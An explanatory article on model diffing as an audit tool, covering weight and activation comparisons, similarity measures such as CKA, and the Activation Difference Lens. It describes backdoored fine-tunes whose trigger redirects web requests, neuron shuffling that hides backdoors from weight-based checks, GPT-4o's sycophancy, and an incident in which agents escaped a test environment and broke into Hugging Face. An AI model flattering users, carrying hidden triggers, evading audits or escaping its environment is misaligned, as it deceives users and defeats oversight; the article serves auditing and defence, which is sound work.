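# Comparing AI models with one another as a way to audit them

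## What an auditor can learn by comparing models

An audit of an AI model examines what the model does and whether its developer describes it truthfully. Auditors usually take one model at a time, ask it questions and score the answers. They can also compare the model with a related one, such as its previous version or the model it was built from. Software engineers have long reviewed updates this way, using a "diff" tool that lists the changed lines so that they read only those. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who reads 50 changed lines instead of a million.

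Comparing two models has much the same aim as comparing two versions of a program, but the method is less similar. A code reviewer can ignore the lines that haven't changed. Further training of a finished model can slightly change nearly all of its numbers, often billions of them, and few of those numbers mean anything on their own. Most of the work is in determining what these changes mean for the model's behaviour. Researchers call this work model diffing.

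*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, which studied the insides of neural networks. Chris Olah, who led the team, pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, 2019) gave an early public description of it as a systematic way to find out how models differ in their high-level concepts, which an overseer could use to follow a model through training. Hubinger warned that the post was his own reading of Olah. The term caught on only with the 2024 work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who proposed reviewing a new model by how it has changed from one already deployed. They also offered a tool for this, the crosscoder, which learns a single list of internal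 concepts for two models at once. The forum topic page *Model Diffing* notes that some researchers use the term only for internal changes that come from fine-tuning. Auditors need a broader definition because they also compare outputs, and models that may not be related.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, and had begun withdrawing it by April 28. The new version's responses flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

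OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in evaluations before launch and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the test results were good. Its early diagnosis was that several changes, each harmless or useful alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

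Tests measure only what somebody thought to test, and comparing models might reveal what they miss. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, write that diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged OpenAI's sycophantic update before release. They did not try this, and their experiments used open models from other families. Anthropic says of the same project that nobody had yet applied the method to frontier models, and that one comparison can turn up thousands of differences, few of which matter. Somebody would still have had to pick sycophancy out of the list and judge it serious enough to stop the launch. OpenAI overrode a warning from its own testers, so better detection would have solved only part of the problem.

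### Three audit questions

An auditor may want to know what a fine-tune changed. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further, and many organisations run fine-tunes they did not make. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a team that hires a supplier to adapt a model and has a short brief of what the supplier was to change. The team has to find out whether the new model does anything else. In Bulut's experiments, the model also has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger phrase switches on. Given the phrase, the model writes code that sends its web requests to a different host. Ordinary testing misses this unless a tester happens to type the phrase.

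An auditor may instead doubt the developer's account of a model's provenance, meaning which weights it started from and what its makers trained it on. A company may say that it trained a model from scratch when it actually altered a competitor's model, perhaps against the licence. Unlike in the supplier's case, the model's ancestor is in dispute.

The remaining question is how two versions of a model differ. A regulator or a large customer faces this question whenever a developer replaces a model already in use. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) observe in *Diff Mining* that developers often build a release by refining the previous one, but their public notes can lack detail. OpenAI conceded that its release notes for the April update did not say enough about what had changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two automatic comparison methods found undocumented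 differences between the preview and stable releases of Google's Gemini.

### What there is to compare inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 270M, the small Google model in Bulut's experiments, has 18 of them. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. The running total, called the residual stream, carries information from one layer to the next. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to score every token in its vocabulary (262,144 tokens for Gemma) and converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

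An auditor can compare two models' weights or their activations. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, arranged in matrices, and they stay fixed while people use it. The activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. The auditor can compare weights without running the suspect model, but comparing activations requires choosing some text and running both models on it.

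A fine-tune starts from a base model. A full fine-tune adjusts all the weights in the layers, while a LoRA adapter leaves them unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a full fine-tune adjusts a million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 trains two matrices of 8,000 numbers each, or 16,000 in total. Either way, the auditor can subtract the base from the fine-tune, matrix by matrix, to get the weight difference: ΔW = W(fine-tune) − W(base). Whether a method works can depend on the kind of fine-tune. When Bulut had a language model read a one-page summary of the weight difference, the model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and none of 48 backdoored adapters.

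Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two vectors are. To compute it, you multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result depends only on direction, not length. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Why neuron 5 need not match neuron 5

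It is tempting to lay two models side by side and compare them number by number. A network with one input and two hidden units, or neurons, is enough to show what can go wrong. Each neuron multiplies the input x by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each times an output weight:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x) − 1 · max(0, x + 1)

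For x = 1 this gives 6 − 2 = 4. If we swap the neurons, the one with input weight 2 comes second and keeps its output weight of 3. The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the output is the same for every x. If we list each neuron's input weight, constant and output weight in turn, the original network is 2, 0, 3, 1, 1, −1 and the swapped one is 1, 1, −1, 2, 0, 3. The cosine similarity of these lists is −0.125, which would suggest that the networks have nothing in common, even though they compute the same function.

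The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) treats such swaps as one of several transformations that change the weights but not the function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adds another transformation that applies to the neurons above. Doubling a neuron's input weight and constant while halving its output weight also leaves the output unchanged.

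If two teams train networks from separate random starting weights, neuron 5 in one has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other, even where both networks have learned the same things. A fine-tune starts from the base model's weights, and ordinary training does not shuffle them, so its neuron 5 is a slightly altered version of the base model's neuron 5. This shared order is a clue to ancestry, but a dishonest developer can remove it by shuffling the neurons afterwards, without affecting the model's performance. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried this on backdoored models. Shuffling hid the backdoors from methods that subtract weights, but methods that compare residual-stream activations or output probabilities still worked, because a shuffled layer adds exactly the same result to the residual stream as before.

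Shuffling also lets auditors quantify their evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) shuffle the neurons of one model many times and measure how similar each shuffled copy is to the other model. If the models are unrelated, the original order is as likely as any shuffled order to give the highest similarity. It would then score higher than all of 999 shuffled copies only once in 1,000 tries, so a result like that has a p-value of 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were unrelated, not the probability that they are unrelated, though people in disputes often read it that way.

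### Choosing the reference model

Every comparison needs a reference model to compare the suspect model with. A fine-tune's base is the obvious reference but is seldom enough on its own, because harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly a weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, hoping that a backdoor's trigger would rank highest. But the token rankings for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of +0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up came from the base model.

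Khilar's remedy was to make a handful of clean fine-tunes (five are enough) and express each token's score as the number of standard deviations above the clean average. The converted score shows whether a token's score is large for this fine-tune in particular. The method recovered nothing without this conversion, but with it a token from the trigger phrase ranked first in all 14 of the ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted.

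Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoored model, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections when compared with the base model alone no longer did when compared with the control. In one of them, a weight-based score had ranked the trigger near the top of the vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The weights showed only that the fine-tuned model had learned to recognize the phrase, not that the phrase switches on a behavior.

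Having a clean model for comparison can matter more than using a sophisticated method. In earlier experiments that Bulut reports, a language model with access to the weights identified the backdoored fine-tune in all 17 pairs when it could compare it with a clean one, but flagged only 2 of the 17 when it judged each model alone. Auditors rarely have such a closely matched clean model, and a poorly matched one can cause false alarms. When the clean fine-tunes came from a different training recipe, Khilar's statistic wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models until Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size. For a closed commercial model, an outsider usually has no clean fine-tunes and no way to make them. Comparison also cannot reveal a flaw that both models share, so a previous version that was already sycophantic is a poor reference for detecting sycophancy.

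Auditors can also use clean models to measure a method's false positive rate, which is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Bulut's reviewer flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes, or 2.2%. Even at a rate this low, most alarms can be false if backdoors are rare. Suppose one fine-tune in a hundred has a backdoor and an auditor screens 10,000. At Bulut's rates, the screen would catch about 85 of the 100 backdoored models but also flag about 217 clean ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. Anyone judging someone else's comparison should ask how many clean models the method was run on and how closely they resembled the suspect model.

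### What each level of access allows

The access a developer gives an auditor determines which of these comparisons the auditor can make. Policy papers distinguish black-box access (questions in, answers out), white-box access (everything inside the model) and a grey area between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, logs and documents, which the other kinds don't include. The grey area is too broad a category for planning a comparison. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes both output probabilities and some internal activations in it, and these support quite different methods.

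| Access | What the auditor compares | What the comparison can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Both models' answers to the same prompts | How two versions behave differently, on the prompts tried |
| Output probabilities | The scores that each model gives to possible next tokens | The above, and often the subject of a fine-tune, even from unrelated text |
| Activations | The numbers inside each model on the same inputs | Which internal concepts changed; whether two models look related |
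| Weights | The matrices themselves | Whether one model descends from another; what a fine-tune changed, without running it |
| Training records | Data, logs and documents, set against the model | Whether the developer's account of the training is true |

An auditor can learn more than one might expect with only the access in the upper rows. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use only the models' answers to produce plain-language descriptions of how two models differ, and check each description statistically. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used output probabilities to recover facts that fine-tuning had implanted, without looking at the weights.

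In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each further level of access helps an auditor, and found that it depends on the task. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. For detecting lies by a language model, access to the hidden layer closest to the output was decisive, and access to layers further from it added little. Access was also decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. They also cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not, though the exercise did not separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data.

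In practice, developers decide how much access outside investigators get, and they can choose to give little. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

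## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Two models can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so an auditor who compares their activations needs a score that does not depend on that order. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores. Each reduces a pair of layers, with perhaps thousands of neurons, to a single number, and most run from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. They take little computing power and can compare models of different sizes, but they are easy to misread.

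The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that all of these scores share. The auditor chooses a set of inputs, runs both models on them, and records each layer's activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. A language model produces activations for every token, so the auditor must first reduce each text to one row, usually by taking the last token's activations or averaging over all tokens. The two matrices must have matching rows but can have different numbers of columns. The auditor then centres each column by subtracting its mean, and computes a score for each pair of layers.

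The auditor also has to decide which differences to ignore. The most obvious is the order of the neurons. A measure can also ignore rotations and reflections of the whole activation space, together called orthogonal transformations, which include reorderings and preserve every distance and angle between inputs. It can ignore uniform scaling, which multiplies all activations by the same number. It can also ignore invertible linear transformations, which may stretch some directions and squash others, provided another transformation can undo them. The more a measure ignores, the more pairs of layers it treats as identical. A fine-tuned model keeps its base model's neuron order, so even ignoring reorderings loses some information when comparing the two, and the auditor can subtract their activations directly instead.

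### Five measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one model's neurons and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many pairs as there are neurons in the smaller set. A common similarity score is the average of the squared correlations. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the directions along which each model's activations vary least, often keeping just enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA.

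Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. For each model, the auditor takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs and records the results in a table. Linear CKA, the usual version, is the cosine similarity of the two models' tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, fills the tables with distances instead and correlates them. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) notes that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA with an extra centring step.

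The orthogonal Procrustes distance treats each model's rows as a cloud of points. It rotates one cloud onto the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. If the auditor first scales both matrices to length 1, the squared distance runs from 0 to 2.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p | Any invertible linear transformation |
| SVCCA | The same, after dropping low-variance directions | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
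| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
| RSA | Correlation of D(X) with D(Y) | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ | Rotations and reflections, and uniform scaling if both matrices have length 1 |

Here X and Y are the centred matrices, ρ₁ to ρₚ are the canonical correlations, p is the number of columns in the narrower matrix, and D lists the distances between all pairs of inputs. ‖M‖ is the length of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ‖M‖∗ is the sum of M's singular values, the factors by which M stretches its main directions.

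### Why CKA displaced CCA

CCA ignores invertible linear transformations on the grounds that a network's next layer could undo them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a measure with this tolerance is uninformative when there are too few inputs for the number of neurons. If a layer has at least as many independent columns as there are inputs, some invertible transformation will turn its matrix into any other matrix of that kind, so a measure that ignores all these transformations has to give all such layers the same score. With four inputs, centring leaves room for only three independent columns, so any two layers with three or more independent neurons get a perfect CCA score, even if both contain random numbers. The layers of BERT base, a small language model from 2018, have 768 neurons each, so CCA scores for them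 are uninformative without well over 768 inputs.

Their other objection to CCA applies regardless of the number of inputs. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to develop similar high-variance directions, so the variance along a direction is informative. CCA ignores it, so two networks that share only their highest-variance directions get the same score as two that share only their lowest-variance ones. Like CCA, CKA adds up the overlaps between the two networks' directions, but it weights each overlap by the variance along both directions.

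"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and at most 10.6% for plain CCA. On transformers, the design behind today's language models, the gap was much smaller and all the measures did reasonably well. Most researchers have used CKA by default since.

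### A lost direction that barely moves the score

The weighting that helps CKA match layers can also hide a change that matters. Suppose an auditor runs two models on four requests. The first two are in English and the last two in French, and the first and third are dangerous. Two patterns describe them:

a = (1, 1, −1, −1) for the language

b = (1, −1, 1, −1) for the danger

Model X has two neurons, with activations 10a and b, while Model Y has only the neuron with activation 10a. Y's layer doesn't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, so later layers can't use it to decide what to refuse.

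To compute linear CKA, we need three products. YᵀX is (400, 0), and the sum of its squares is 160,000. XᵀX has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √(160,000 + 16), or about 400.02. YᵀY is 400. The score is

160,000 / (400.02 × 400) ≈ 0.99995

RSA gives about 0.99999. SVCCA with the usual 99% threshold gives exactly 1, because a accounts for 99.01% of X's variance and the method drops b before the comparison. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling, is 0.0099 out of a possible 2, which is also small, but as a share of the maximum it is about a hundred times CKA's shortfall from 1.

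CCA matches a perfectly and finds no match for b, so the mean squared correlation over X's two directions is 0.5. The formula in the table would give 1, because it divides by the number of columns in the narrower model, which is one here. This difference is less likely to mislead with a real fine-tune, which normally has as many neurons as its base.

The activations along b are a tenth the size of those along a, so their variance is a hundredth as large and their weight in CKA is one ten-thousandth as large. But a later layer can multiply b by ten, so a small direction can still control what the model does. CKA may hardly change if a fine-tune adds or removes a behaviour that depends on such a direction.

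Trained networks do represent some features much more strongly than others. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It got both right on new data, but the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the complex one only about 5%. According to RSA, this network closely resembled one trained on the simple feature alone and hardly resembled one trained on the complex feature alone. Even networks trained only on the complex feature did not look particularly similar to one another. A high score doesn't cover everything a network computes, but it is still useful to an auditor because strong features do matter to the computation, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024)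 points out.

### How the measures do in tests

Choosing between similarity measures requires pairs of models whose true difference is known. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT base one by one, starting with the one of lowest variance. As they did so, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining directions to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

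| Measure | Share of directions deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA, a variant that gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations, performs best here but failed a different check. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. An audit using such a measure would flag differences caused by harmless randomness.

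One of their experiments resembles an auditor's situation. It used 100 fine-tunes of a single BERT model, all trained on the same data with different random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues measured how much each fine-tune's activations on ordinary questions differed from those of the best one, and checked whether this predicted the gap in accuracy on the trick questions. The rank correlation was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So comparing activations on ordinary questions gave some information about a failure that those questions did not trigger. When the models also differed in their original training, the correlations on two other stress tests fell to between 0.03 and 0.24, too weak to be useful.

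Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a larger benchmark with six tests, 24 measures and 14 network designs. No measure was best in every case. Averaged over the tests, CKA came first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs. In one test, the researchers planted a clue in the training data that gave away the right answer, reliably for some groups of models and at random for others, and checked whether each measure could tell the groups apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network but only 0.38 for BERT, despite ranking first for language models overall. The best measures for BERT, which compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, reached 0.64. An auditor would want to know when two models give the same answers for different reasons, and CKA, the most popular measure, was poor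 at showing this for BERT.

Seemingly minor choices in data preparation also matter. ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the matrices are first scaled to the same length. In a test of whether BERT models had learned from true or randomized labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. A similarity score is hard to check if the report doesn't explain exactly how it was computed.

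### Scores that arise by chance

Using few inputs pushes CKA up. If two layers of d neurons each contain only random numbers, their expected CKA over n inputs is roughly d/(n + d) rather than 0. With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 texts, that is 0.8. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than there are neurons, so the inflation tends to be milder, but it doesn't disappear. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared artificial networks with brain recordings and found that standard CKA barely changed when the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, whereas a corrected version called debiased CKA did change.

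Recording few neurons has the opposite effect. An auditor may be in this position if a developer hands over only a sample of each layer's activations. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived the size of the error for CKA that already corrects for the number of inputs. If the activations spread over γ directions and the auditor samples Q neurons from each model independently, the true score shrinks by a factor of about

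1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

Two perfectly matched representations with 300 equally strong directions would score about 0.40 if 200 neurons were sampled from each model. Kang and colleagues explain that the score shrinks because, with few neurons, only the strongest directions in the sample still line up with those of the full layer, and the rest become noise. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for both kinds of sampling, and in simulations it recovered the true value of 1.

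Searching for the best match inflates scores too. Comparing two 32-layer models layer by layer gives 1,024 scores, and the highest of these will look impressive even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction for this and for the effect of few inputs, and it works with any of the measures:

1. Compute the score as planned, including any search for the best pair of layers.
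2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one of the models, using the same shuffle in all its layers, so that the rows no longer correspond.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, and repeat with a few hundred different shuffles.
4. Find the threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real one among them.
5. Report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold.

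If the raw score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. The method assumes the inputs are interchangeable, so an auditor whose prompts come in clusters, such as ten paraphrases of each question, has to shuffle in a way that preserves the clusters.

### What two unrelated models should score

A calibrated score above 0 shows that two models respond to the inputs in related ways, but not that one descends from the other, because models with no common origin also come to resemble each other. Researchers disagree about how much. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when one learns from text and another from images. If that is right, scores for unrelated models will keep rising, and a high score will become weaker evidence of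 copying.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibration on 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, using 1,024 images and their texts. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in calibrated CKA with model size. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of the ten inputs closest to each input the two models have in common. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the overall layout.

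*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links the two models share. On the same 204 pairs, this score generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. When the distances also had to match, so that a 10% mismatch reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its former value and the link score to 35%. Making the requirement stricter also flattened the rise with model size. So unrelated models seem to group the same inputs together, both locally and globally, but the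 distances between inputs are much less similar.

For an auditor, the more telling result is that all 204 pairs beat chance on both measures, even though one model in each pair had learned from text and the other from images. The shuffled inputs represent two models with nothing in common, and hardly any pair of competent models fits that description. This baseline is far easier to beat than the one Zhu and colleagues created by shuffling neurons, which tests whether two models were trained separately. Anyone who uses CKA as evidence of origin, as some fingerprinting methods do, needs to know how high models known to be unrelated score.

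No single figure will serve as that baseline, because similarity scores depend on both the training data and the inputs used for the comparison. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical small networks on separate noisy samples of the same data. Using a measure based on neighbours, they found that the networks resembled each other more when the data was cleaner. With more training data, the resemblance fell and then rose, with its lowest point around where a network can only just fit its training set. Networks with more similar representations did not always perform better. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether scores carry over from one dataset to another depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less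 on their design or size. An auditor should therefore compute the baseline on the same inputs as the disputed pair, using unrelated models of similar size and training.

### Using the scores in an audit

CKA values have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) remarks. A score of 0.9, for example, does not mean that two models agree 90% of the time. One version of CKA also deviated significantly from the results of a practical test of similarity, in which the early layers of one model feed into the later layers of another. Scores are easier to interpret when compared with one another, for example to see which of several models group together or which layers of a fine-tuned model moved furthest from the base model.

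*ParaBridge* (2026) reports a clear case of the latter. The base model processes speech, and the fine-tune was meant to make its replies reflect how a speaker sounds. CKA between the two stayed above 0.998 up to layer 46 of 48, with clear differences only in the last two layers. As the four-request example shows, a score of 0.998 can't rule out an important change in the earlier layers, so the researchers also copied the fine-tune's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how far the base model's predictions shifted. Copying had almost no effect at the middle layers they tried but a large effect at layer 47. This is much better evidence than the CKA scores, though the researchers copied an average over each input's tokens, which could hide a change confined to a few tokens.

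An auditor can learn more from CKA by choosing inputs to suit a specific question. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) looks for the layers in which fine-tuning disrupted a model's decisions about which requests to refuse. It measures how much each layer's representations changed on harmful requests and divides that by how much they changed on harmless ones. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of a model with 3 billion weights and reached 1.50 in a model with 7 billion. Simple classifiers trained on the activations confirmed that the layers around the peak held information about whether the model would refuse. The method worked because the researchers already suspected that refusals had changed.

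The scores can also conflict with what the models do. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. An auditor who finds a change in behaviour but a CKA near 1 at every layer should therefore suspect the measure before doubting the change. However, two models can give similar answers using quite different representations.

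Even with a reliable ranking of layers, an auditor who examines only the layer with the lowest similarity score could easily miss the components that produce a fine-tuned model's new behaviour. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models to classify sentiment, answer questions and translate. They estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to the task by comparing its activity on normal inputs with its activity on inputs whose key words were masked. The components that mattered most were concentrated in certain layers, which were largely unrelated to the layers that had changed most.

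## Reading a fine-tune from its average activation differences

A similarity score can show how much a layer changed in fine-tuning, but not what the change was about. To investigate that, an auditor can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other and examine the difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that these differences often reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the text is unrelated to that subject. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

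### How the lens works

The auditor runs the base model and the fine-tune on 10,000 ordinary web texts and records each model's middle-layer activations at the first five tokens of each text. Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tune's gives 50,000 difference vectors. The auditor then averages these at each of the five positions, which leaves five vectors.

Averaging activation differences across texts removes most of what depends on the particular text. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the differences on three texts are (2.1, 0.5), (1.9, −0.6) and (2.0, 0.1). Their average is (2, 0). The second neuron's changes cancel out, leaving the shift in the first neuron that fine-tuning causes regardless of the text.

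This shift is a vector, and one way to interpret it is to project it onto the vocabulary, which means finding the tokens it makes most likely. The simplest method, the logit lens, treats the vector as the last layer's output and uses the model's final step to score every token. Another method, Patchscope, first passes the vector through the fine-tune's later layers. The auditor gives the model a prompt with a repetition pattern, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with the average difference. If the model continues the pattern, it predicts a token that matches the inserted vector.

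Patchscope's results depend on the prompt's wording and on how much the auditor scales the vector. Minder and colleagues used three prompts and kept only the tokens that ranked high in all of them. They also tried 30 scales and had a language model choose the one that gave the largest set of related tokens. This selection could make noise look meaningful, but the difference yielded far more relevant tokens than either model's average activations did alone.

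The auditor can also use the vector for steering, which means adding it to the model's activations at every token while the model writes. The auditor scales the vector up as far as possible without making the text incoherent. This exaggerates the shift that fine-tuning produced, so the model's answers become more like the fine-tuning data.

Minder and colleagues tried both readings on a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", but an arrow had 95% of the probability, probably because the prompt is full of arrows.

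The lens was less informative about a Gemma 3 1B model trained on false advice about baking cakes. The top token was "Culinary", and the steered answer to the same request began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". From such results, an AI agent concluded that the training data consisted of technical, scientific-sounding cooking instructions. It got the topic right but did not exactly state any of the false advice, such as baking at 450°F or using butter straight from the freezer.

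### Testing the lens on 33 models

The cat and cake models are two of the study's 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers trained to have a known flaw or quirk. The 33 came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights and were of four kinds. A language model with access to the right answer graded each description of the fine-tuning from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

| Kind | Models | What the training involved | Enough for a grade of 2 | Needed for a grade of 5 |
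|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | 40,000 invented documents that treat a false story as true | The rough topic | Over 75% of the key facts in general terms and at least 25% exactly |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice in one field, which can make a model behave badly in others | The field | The field, and that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number lists that pass on a preference without mentioning it | Something about animals | A love of one particular animal |
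| Taboo game | 6 | Giving hints about a secret word without saying it | A guess close to the word | The game and the word |

To avoid relying on their own interpretations, Minder and colleagues gave the lens results to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. It received the tokens from both projections at all five positions, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of further prompts to the fine-tune and the model it came from. Chat-only agents, which didn't have the lens, got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. They could also question both models, so the experiment measures what the activations add beyond access to a reference model.

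| Agent | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues say the agent with the lens was more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The second figure is fragile because 1% of 33 models is less than one model. When they repeated the test once with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent, 60% of models got at least a 4 with the lens, ten times the 6% without it. The advantage also varied with the kind of model. Chat-only agents did very well on the taboo models, which openly play their game.

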